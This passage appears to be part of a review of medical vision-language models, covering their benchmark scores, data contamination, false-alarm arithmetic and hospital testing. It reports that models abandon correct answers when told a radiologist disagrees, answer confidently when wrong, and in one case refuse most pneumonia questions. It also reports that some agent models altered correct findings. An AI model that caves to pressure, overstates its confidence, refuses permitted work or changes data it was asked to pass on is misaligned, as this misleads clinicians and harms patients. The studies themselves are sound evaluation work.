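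The open questions support this explanation. Another language model judges those replies, so they don't need to contain an option letter, and the medical models' large deficits disappear. On open whole-image questions, Lingshu-7B scores 0.047 against 0.043 for its base, and LLaVA-Med scores 0.018 against 0.014 for LLaVA. But all of these scores are so low that a large deficit could hardly appear. The researchers' profiles by field of medicine also put Lingshu-7B slightly ahead of its base, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

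Medical tuning may add less when the base model is stronger. OctoMed-2-8B, built on Qwen3-VL, scores 0.342 on whole images, 0.021 more than Qwen3-VL-8B, while the first OctoMed gained 0.102 over Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On both kinds of marked region, OctoMed-2 scores lower than Qwen3-VL-8B.

Models tuned on more data tended to outperform their base models more often (R² = 0.41). With only about six pairs, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and the models also differ in size and training method.

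### Gains that don't carry over

The central result of the study comes from comparing the old benchmarks with the matching parts of MMBU. Every tuned model beat its base on the old set (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA), but the gains often failed to appear on similar images from other sources:

| Tuned model | VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA | Matching parts of MMBU |
|---|---|---|
| OctoMed | better than base | better than base |
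| MedGemma | better than base | about the same |
| Lingshu (both sizes) | better than base | worse than base |

D'Cunha and colleagues plot these changes but give no exact figures. They suggest the tuned models may have trained on data related to the old benchmarks, but say their comparison does not isolate this cause. The two sets of questions differ in wording, answer options and scoring. Unreadable replies could also explain some of the loss, at least for Lingshu-7B.

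Other evidence makes familiarity a plausible explanation. For example, OpenMedReason's training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's SLAKE score far more than its scores on unfamiliar benchmarks. To test this directly for MMBU, researchers could tune two copies of the same base model with the same recipe, leave the old benchmarks' data out of one copy's training data, and run both copies on both sets of questions.

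A benchmark can also be familiar to a model because its images resemble those used in training. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched for near matches to test images among 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a common source of medical training data. With one image encoder, 19.8% of SLAKE's test images had a very close match, and with a stricter encoder, 4.2% did. For VQA-RAD the figure was at most 0.9%. When they inspected 20 flagged images, nearly all the matches showed the same view of a different patient. SLAKE's images therefore resemble images commonly used in training, but the search found no clear copies.

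They also tested whether models had been trained on the questions. A model trained on a benchmark in its published order should assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed this pattern on SLAKE. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five models tested showed it, including MedGemma, while BLIP-2, an older general model, did not. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base of Lingshu-7B and OctoMed, so exposure to SLAKE may have raised the base's score as well as theirs. Comparing them on SLAKE could therefore either understate or overstate what tuning adds.

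Xu, Wu and Ryu recommend VQA-RAD as the safer benchmark because none of the four models they tested on it showed signs of exposure. That advice doesn't apply to a model tuned on VQA-RAD's training questions.

Overlap between training and test sources doesn't always produce a large gain. *MedLVR* (2026), a medically tuned model, was trained on scans from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection that also supplied SLAKE's CT and MRI images. Its method added 2.7 points on SLAKE, but 6.0 on VQA-RAD and 10.2 on the medical part of MMMU, neither of which shares a source with the training data. The comparison is weakened because the benchmarks didn't leave equal room for improvement.

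### How high the scores are

Open models make many errors on MMBU, with or without medical tuning. InternVL3.5-8B, a general model, is the best open model on closed whole-image questions, scoring 0.381 against 0.199 for random guessing. Opus-5 leads the main table at 0.478. On the open-ended version of the same questions, no open model scores more than 0.111.

Most of the models' above-chance performance seems to depend on the image. When D'Cunha and colleagues ran five open models on closed questions without the images, the average score was 0.182, almost exactly the chance level of 0.180.

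All the open models in the main table score below chance at choosing the right box. Qwen2.5-VL-32B comes closest, scoring 0.092 where chance is 0.172. Unreadable replies probably also lower these scores. The results therefore show that the models can't do the task as set, but they are a poor measure of how well the models locate things.

A second test used different prompts on about 25,000 of the questions. The models reasoned step by step, and the prompt told them details such as the kind of imaging, the body part and any stain. It included newer models, but no medically tuned ones:

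| Task | Qwen3.8-27B (open) | GPT-6-Astra | Opus-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, closed | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.580 |
| Whole image, open | 0.169 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Region in a box, closed | 0.325 | 0.437 | 0.468 |
| Region in a box, open | 0.141 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| Outlined region, closed | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| Outlined region, open | 0.334 | 0.495 | 0.517 |
| Choosing the right box | 0.243 | 0.598 | 0.612 |
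| Drawing a box | 0.013 | 0.296 | 0.243 |
| **Average** | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.453 |

Qwen3.8-27B, the newest open model in the study, matches GPT-6-Astra on closed whole-image questions, where it classifies an image from a list of options. Its overall average is 0.153 lower, and just over half of that gap comes from the two detection tasks, where it is much weaker at finding something in the image.

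Scores from the two tests are not comparable. Opus-5 scored 0.203 for choosing the right box in the main test and 0.488 in the second. Even the order of two models can change with the set-up. In an older version of the test, MedGemma-1.5 scored slightly higher than the first MedGemma on closed questions (0.309 against 0.299), but it scores lower on all four closed tasks in the main table. A difference of a few hundredths between a tuned model and its base may therefore also depend on the set-up.

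### Pairs tested on radiology

MMBU covers microscopy, skin photographs and laboratory biology as well as radiology. D'Cunha and colleagues chart the scores by kind of imaging but give no table for radiology. Across the 35 kinds, medical models beat general ones in 62% of comparisons. The medical models did best on near-infrared imaging and two forms of microscopy, none of which is radiology. The subsets that match VQA-RAD and SLAKE give the best indication of radiology performance in MMBU, but the reported results for the old benchmarks also include pathology.

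*Lost in the Hype*, a smaller study, compares medical models with their base models after fine-tuning both on three sets of radiology images (breast ultrasound, chest CT and children's chest X-rays). Three medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat it by averages of 0.6 to 1.4 points. MedGemma-4B finished 1.7 points behind Gemma 3, while MedGemma 1.5 finished 1.2 points ahead. The ultrasound scores are consistent with a test set of 150 images, in which one image changes the score by 0.7 points, so none of these differences means much. For a hospital with labelled images and one narrow task, the choice between a medical model and its base may hardly matter.

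McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, compared models without fine-tuning them. They used 100 images for each of four tasks, half of them showing the disease, and varied the wording of the questions. On brain tumours in MRI, MedGemma's average F1 was 83 against 70 for Gemma 3, while LLaVA-Med scored 25 against 66 for LLaVA. On pneumonia in chest X-rays, the percentages of right answers and refusals depended heavily on the wording:

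| Question | Gemma 3, right | Gemma 3, refused | MedGemma, right | MedGemma, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose: A) pneumonia, B) no pneumonia | 56 | 6 | 56 | 0 |
| Choose: A) no pneumonia, B) pneumonia | 52 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Is the image normal? | 56 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Is the image abnormal? | 51 | 10 | 68 | 0 |
| Is pneumonia present? (with signs listed) | 41 | 45 | 76 | 0 |
| Is pneumonia present? | 15 | 84 | 72 | 1 |

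Tuning made no apparent difference on the first question and produced a 57-point gain on the last, but neither result alone accurately measures its effect. Gemma 3 refused to answer the last question for 84 of the 100 images, and most of the 57-point gap comes from those refusals.

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical tuning gives no consistent advantage. That is fair across all four tasks, which include skin cancer and tissue slides, but MedGemma did better on pneumonia than this suggests. It was right on about 70% of the questions it answered, and Gemma 3 on about 60%. With the best wording for each model, as Jeong and colleagues would compare them, MedGemma leads by 76% to 56%. The X-rays came from CheXpert, which MedGemma's developers did not use in training. The average F1 scores are much closer, at about 59 and 54, but F1 is misleading here because a model that always answered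 "pneumonia" would score 67.

LLaVA-Med got exactly 50 of the 100 pneumonia images right with every wording of the question, and its F1 was always 0 or 67, so for each wording it evidently gave the same answer to every image.

### Two tuned versions of one base

Two medical versions of the same general model give the clearest sign that the tuning recipe matters. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested the general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the two medical versions, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Lingshu-7B, on 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The questions covered seven findings, each present in 432 images and absent in another 432. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they also used SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined the affected area.

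| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Lingshu-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all seven findings | 51.8 | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Masses detected | 3.0 | 0.7 | 61.6 |
| Effusions (fluid around the lung) detected | 0.0 | 0.7 | 70.1 |
| Pneumothoraces detected | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.1 |
| Pneumothorax, AUROC | 58.6 | 64.1 | 84.1 |
| Pneumothoraces detected, SIIM-ACR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.1 |
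| False alarms, SIIM-ACR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed every pneumothorax under all four prompts tested. HuatuoGPT-Vision did no better despite its medical tuning, but Lingshu detected most of the cases. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger general model, found only 19 of the 432 cases in ChestX-ray14.

Lingshu's AUROC is 25 points higher than its base's. A general shift towards answering yes would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it cannot fully explain Lingshu's gain. A probe of the models' internal numbers also detected pneumothorax better with Lingshu than with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (an AUROC of 85.1% against 71.6% on SIIM-ACR). Tuning therefore seems to have improved how the model represents the disease as well as how it answers.

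The probe may be partly detecting the treatment rather than the disease. Doctors often drain a pneumothorax through a tube, and many positive images in ChestX-ray14 show a tube. When Kale and Bajwa kept only positive images without a visible tube, the probe's AUROC for Lingshu fell from 78.6% to 59.8%. That subset has only 92 images, and a language model had labeled which images showed tubes. The outlines in SIIM-ACR confirm that a pneumothorax is present but don't rule out a tube in the same image.

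It is also unclear whether these X-rays were unfamiliar to Lingshu. Both collections are public, and Kale and Bajwa don't report whether Lingshu's training data included them. If Lingshu did train on them, its lead would show that tuning can teach an open model to recognise a collapsed lung, but not how well that skill carries over to another hospital's scans.

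## What the gaps mean for clinical use

Suppose a hospital tests a model on a set of scans, half of them abnormal. The model correctly labels 75% of the abnormal scans and 70% of the normal ones, so its accuracy is 72.5%. That looks respectable compared with the open models' scores on abnormality questions.

In routine work, far fewer scans may be abnormal. If 5% are, then 10,000 scans include 500 abnormal ones, and the model flags 375 of them and misses 125. It also flags 2,850 of the 9,500 normal scans, so only 375 of the 3,225 scans it flags, or about 12%, are abnormal.

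The same calculation works for any model. Let p be the share of scans that are abnormal, s the share of abnormal scans that the model catches (its sensitivity) and c the share of normal scans that it clears (its specificity). Then

share of alarms that are right = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p))

The model in the table is the same in every row. Only the mix of scans changes.

| Abnormal scans | Alarms that are right | Cleared scans that are abnormal |
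|---|---|---|
| 71.9% (the mix in RadImageNet-VQA) | 86% | 48% |
| 50% | 71% | 26% |
| 5% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.4% |

The model misses a quarter of the abnormal scans in every row, even though the last column looks more reassuring as disease gets rarer. Overall accuracy is also misleading. When 5% of scans are abnormal, the model is right about 70% of the time, while a program that calls every scan normal is right 95% of the time without detecting any abnormalities.

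Lingshu-7B has the same problem on the SIIM-ACR X-rays. It detected 86.1% of collapsed lungs but also flagged 25.0% of the X-rays without one. If 2% of a hospital's chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, about 7% of the X-rays Lingshu-7B flagged would be true cases.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the model is used. An emergency department might accept many to catch one more collapsed lung, but a screening service that has to follow up every alarm might not. Microsoft Research's *Introducing CARE-X* reports that models that write free text typically give no calibrated confidence, so clinicians can't adjust the balance between missed disease and false alarms.

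With an open model, a hospital can read the probability of "Yes" directly and set its own cut-off, but that cut-off needs testing. *RadRef* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring radiology reports, compares how well four open medical models separate findings that radiologists had reported from findings they had ruled out. RadVLM-7B did best, with an AUROC of 87.8%, followed by MedGemma-27B at 82.4%, Lingshu-32B at 69.6% and MedGemma-4B at 58.7%. However, only 6.5% of RadVLM-7B's probabilities fell outside the range of 25% to 75%, so a hospital that used it to flag findings above 75% would get hardly any alarms.

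### Uses for a model that recognises the scan

The formula does not depend on whether the model can name the kind of scan or the organ. A model could identify every brain CT correctly and miss every haemorrhage. Naming the scan and organ is also of little use to the doctor, who ordered the scan and knows what it is. The scanner normally writes the kind of scan, and often the body part, into the file's header.

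Headers are sometimes missing, for example when someone exports a scan as an ordinary picture, and some are wrong. A model that recognises scans could label an old archive, sort images for a research project or check that an attached image matches the request. Qwen3-VL-8B detected nearly all the mismatched images in Multi-Med, so it could probably do the last of these tasks. An error in this kind of work usually does little harm, provided that nobody makes a treatment decision from the label.

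Clerical work around a scan may also suit these models. *ABRA* (2026) tests whether models can operate radiology software as agents, which includes opening scans, reading header tags and submitting results. In its "Oracle" setting, the model receives the correct findings and has to enter them. In the "Real" setting, it doesn't. These are the outcome scores, from 0 to 1, for marking findings and for assigning a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion in breast imaging:

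| Model | Marking, Oracle | Marking, Real | BI-RADS, Oracle | BI-RADS, Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (open) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

None of the ten models tested scored above 0.25 for marking findings in the Real setting. The open models handled the software about as well as the proprietary ones, so a hospital could plausibly use an open model to file a radiologist's findings. That would still need supervision, because some of the smaller models altered correct findings instead of passing them on unchanged.

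### Seven models and 180 images from Aachen

In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues at Aachen's university hospital tested models on 60 X-rays, 60 CT scans and 60 MRI scans from the hospital's archive. Two radiologists picked the image from each that showed the problem most clearly. Each model answered "What is the most likely diagnosis?" twice, first with the image alone and then with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added.

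The researchers used five commercial models and two open ones, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-Med-v1.5, between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models. Over both rounds, accuracy ranged from 8.1% for LLaVA to 29.2% for Gemini 2.0.

| Model | Correct, image only | Correct, image and history | False findings or misnamed scans, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 60.0 |
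| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12.2 | 26.7 | 83.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 86.1 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 2.2 | 18.9 | 82.2 |

Von der Stück and colleagues conclude that models need medical training before clinical use, but the results for LLaVA-Med, the only medically tuned model they tested, give this little support. From the image alone, LLaVA-Med got 4 of 180 diagnoses right and the general-purpose LLaVA got 10. With the patient's history added, LLaVA-Med got 34 and LLaVA got 19. Medical tuning seems to have improved LLaVA-Med's use of the history more than its use of the image, though the two models aren't closely matched.

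Across all seven models, the history raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%. The researchers did not test the models on the history alone, so it is unclear how much of the 24.0% depended on the scan.

The errors fit the pattern in the benchmarks. In the image-only round, 81.4% of replies described a finding that was not there, such as a fracture in a normal spine, but only 6.8% misnamed the kind of scan or the body region. The 6.8% may slightly understate how often the models misidentify them, because the prompt didn't ask for the kind of scan, and replies that left it out couldn't get it wrong. This error rate fell to 2.5% when the prompt included the history, but that prompt also specified whether the image was an X-ray, CT or MRI.

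A doctor would have trouble spotting the wrong answers by reading them. Radiologists judged whether the findings each model described would fit its own diagnosis, even if those findings were not in the image. Gemini 2.0's findings fit its diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, but only 65 of its diagnoses in that round were correct. So in at least 107 cases, it supported a wrong diagnosis with findings that fit it.

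A radiologist had already found the slice that mattered, which made the models' task easier than routine work. But the models saw only that one image, whereas radiologists normally scroll through the whole scan, and this made the task harder. The study compares the models with the confirmed diagnosis. It had no human readers working under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how a radiologist would have done with a single image.

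### Radiologists and frontier models on hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five proprietary models on the same 50 difficult cases, each with one definite diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one half a point. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

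Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. The trainees scored 45%. On a 50-case test, the web result is only three points out of 50 higher, and it falls within the trainees' margin of error, which reached 52%. The model's gain over GPT-5 is much larger than its lead over the trainees.

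The team then built a second version with 200 cases, which tests whether a model leaves a case to a doctor when it should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer given with full confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, came close to the radiologists.

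The maximum works out at ten points per case. A model that answers every case with full confidence and is right a share q of the time would therefore score

2,000 × (2q − 1)

A model with 40% accuracy scores −400 under this rule. If it gave the same 80 correct answers and responded "I don't know" to the other 120 cases, it would score 800, more than any model in the test. Abstaining instead of answering wrongly would also be valuable in a hospital, because unanswered cases go to a radiologist anyway.

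Open models and medically tuned ones did badly at this. According to The Decoder, they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence, and they trailed the radiologists by much more than the best proprietary models did. So the best models' rapid progress on this test is a poor guide to the models that a hospital can download.

The first version of the test deliberately included only difficult cases with a definite diagnosis, so it measured how well readers name a disease but not how often they raise false alarms on healthy patients. A model could match radiologists on such a test and still raise many false alarms in a department where most scans are normal.

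### Poor images

Benchmark images are mostly clean, but in hospitals patients move, low-dose scans come out grainy and metal implants leave streaks. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured how such problems affect models by damaging the images in existing benchmarks in 18 ways. Three radiologists set two levels of damage. The milder level left the signs of disease intact, and the more severe one made diagnosis difficult but still possible. The team tested 40 models on the resulting 24,894 questions.

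Damage to the images lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points, from 62.4% to 58.8%. The drop was almost the same for open general models (3.7 points), medically tuned models (3.6) and proprietary models (3.6). Lingshu-32B was about 12 points more accurate on the damaged images than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but medical tuning had not made it more resistant to the damage, which lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points and the base model's by 4.6.

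Liu and colleagues' averages show a smaller drop in accuracy at the severe level than the collapse they describe. The average drop of 3.6 points combines both levels, so even if mild damage had no effect, severe damage would have lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average. Individual models and kinds of damage vary more. Changes in brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, motion by 4.6, and scanner artefacts, such as the streaks in a CT made from too few views, by 5.4. Scanner artefacts may do the most harm because everyday photographs contain nothing like those streaks.

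Accuracy fell most on anatomy questions, by 4.5 points compared with 2.2 for diagnosis. That matters even for modest uses such as labelling an old archive, which will contain many poor images. The smaller drop on diagnosis isn't evidence of robustness, because open general models scored 22.5% on those questions, about what guessing would give with four or five options, and so had little accuracy to lose.

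The team also asked each question ten times and measured how much a model's answers agreed. As the images got worse, accuracy fell but agreement stayed high, so the models became more overconfident. In one case, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT but missed it on a damaged copy where it was still visible, with similar confidence both times. A hospital therefore can't rely on repeated answers to catch scans that a model reads badly, and would do better to check image quality separately.

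### A doctor who suggests the wrong answer

Doctors rarely send a scan without an opinion. They write "pneumonia?" on the request, or they disagree with the first reading. False suggestions in Multi-Med misled even its top-ranked model most of the time. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) gave three general and three medically tuned models a harsher test, using questions each model had already answered correctly.

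They then told the model that a senior radiologist disagreed and preferred a particular wrong answer. In separate conversations, they attributed the wrong answer to a panel of five radiologists or to professional guidelines. The "kept" columns show how often the model stuck to its correct answer, averaged over the three kinds of pressure. Confidence is the probability the model had assigned to its original answer, and the last column is Aranya and Desai's score for caving in, where higher is worse.

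| Model | Kept, VQA-RAD (%) | Kept, SLAKE (%) | Confidence, VQA-RAD | Caving score, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 30.3 | 18.5 | 0.833 | 0.554 |
| **Medically tuned** | | | | |
| LLaVA-Med | 13.9 | 22.0 | 0.786 | 0.675 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 0.602 | 0.575 |
| MedGemma | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.943 | 0.918 |

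Medical tuning does not reliably stop a model from abandoning a correct answer. MedGemma almost never kept one, and Qwen3-VL never did. LLaVA-Med kept correct answers more often than LLaVA, but on VQA-RAD the general model IDEFICS2 kept them most often.

A model that ignored every objection would score 100% on this test but would be useless when the senior radiologist was right. Aranya and Desai acknowledge this, but they challenged the models only on correct answers. Repeating the test on wrong answers, with the radiologist suggesting the correct one, would show whether a model checks the suggestion against the image or just accepts it.

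Their main conclusion is that there is a trade-off: models that invent less are more easily swayed. The evidence for it is weak, because both measures depend on confidence. The caving score is

average over all challenges of (confidence × 1 if the model gave way, 0 if it didn't)

For a model that always gives way, the caving-in score is its average confidence, as the last two columns show for Qwen3-VL. The measure of invention compares the model's output on a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred copy of the scan and calculates how uncertain the resulting word probabilities are, without checking replies against the image. A confident model will therefore tend to score well on invention and badly on caving in, even if the two are unrelated. With only six models, the correlation between their average scores was not statistically significant either.

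The finding that nearly all the models give way to an opinion in the prompt doesn't depend on that argument. It means that a model can't give an independent second opinion if the prompt includes the first. A hospital could ask the model before the doctor records a view. Leaving information out of the prompt can lower accuracy, since the Aachen models were more than twice as accurate when given the patient's complaint. The prompt can therefore probably include age and symptoms, but it should leave out a suspected diagnosis such as "pneumonia?"

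### Why hospitals still want open models

Privacy is one reason to run a model on the hospital's own computers. Researchers who tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on radiology exam questions also cited customisation and, if the hospital compresses the model, potentially lower running costs (AuntMinnie, *Can an open-source large language model make the grade in radiology?*).

A downloaded open model also stays the same until the hospital changes it, so test results can remain valid for years if the scanners and patients don't change much. A company can replace or withdraw the version behind an online service, and the hospital then can't infer much about the new version from its tests of the old one.

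Being able to fine-tune on local scans is perhaps the strongest reason for a hospital to choose an open model. In RadImageNet-VQA, three open models could tell abnormal slices from normal ones only after fine-tuning. But MedGemma lost accuracy on radiology questions after fine-tuning on skin photographs, and compression can also change a model's answers. Each change produces a new model, which the hospital has to test again itself because no supplier will do it.

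Under US law, software that analyses a medical image to help diagnose a patient is a medical device, and the exemption for some decision-support software doesn't cover image analysis. A company that sells such software generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and publishing a model's weights doesn't provide that authorisation. Google states in MedGemma's model card that the model's outputs are not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and that anyone building on the model must validate it for their particular use.

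In the European Union, the rules for medical devices already apply. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body has to assess. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to August 2, 2028 for such devices, and to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring.

### What to test before use

Public benchmarks can't replace a hospital's own test, and some become unusable over time. Harrison.ai, a company that sells radiology AI, built RadBench from 105 X-ray cases with questions on presence, position, side, diagnosis and kind of scan. Part of it came from MedPix, which also supplied VQA-RAD's images. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), MedPix has since closed permanently, and only 69 usable cases remain for the open-ended questions, too few for a fair comparison of models.

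A local test should keep the question categories apart, because they need different reference answers and their errors have different consequences.

| Category | Where the right answer comes from | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Modality and organ | Scanner's header, with a sample checked by hand | Wrong labels per 1,000 scans |
| Abnormality | Radiologists' reports, with a second reading of doubtful cases | Abnormal scans caught and normal scans cleared |
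| Condition | Reports and follow-up | The same two figures for each disease |
| Position | Sides and outlines that radiologists mark | Wrong sides and missed small lesions |

The images should come from the hospital's own scanners and include the poor ones. The simplest way to get a realistic mix is to take every scan over some period, but that can require a great many. The margin of error for the share of abnormal scans caught is about

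1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

where n is the number of abnormal scans. For a model that catches 75%, a margin of 5 points takes about 290 abnormal scans. If 5% of scans are abnormal, the hospital needs 5,800 scans to find them, and for a disease in 1% of scans it needs 29,000.

A cheaper option is to collect extra abnormal scans, measure s and c separately, and put the hospital's true disease frequency into the formula for alarms. This works only if the extra cases are typical. Textbook examples are easier to spot than the disease seen in routine practice, so the hospital should take all the cases from a given period rather than pick the clearest ones.

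The hospital should ask about findings in true and false pairs, and add a text-only run that keeps the patients' histories in the prompt. A third run, with a wrong diagnosis added to the request, would show how easily a doctor's mistaken suspicion changes the answer.

Radiologists need to review the errors because an error count gives the same weight to mistaking a harmless cyst for a scar as to mistaking a collapsed lung for a normal one. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), a radiologist marked in advance which answer options for 200 radiology questions would be unsafe or high-risk, and a second radiologist marked them all again without seeing the first one's labels. A hospital could do the same for its own questions and set a limit on dangerous errors before anyone sees the model's score.

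The last stage is to run the model on current patients without showing its answers to the doctors treating them. Radiologists read the scans as usual, and the hospital later compares their readings with the model's answers. This shows how many alarms the model raises per day and how many false ones a radiologist would have had to check.
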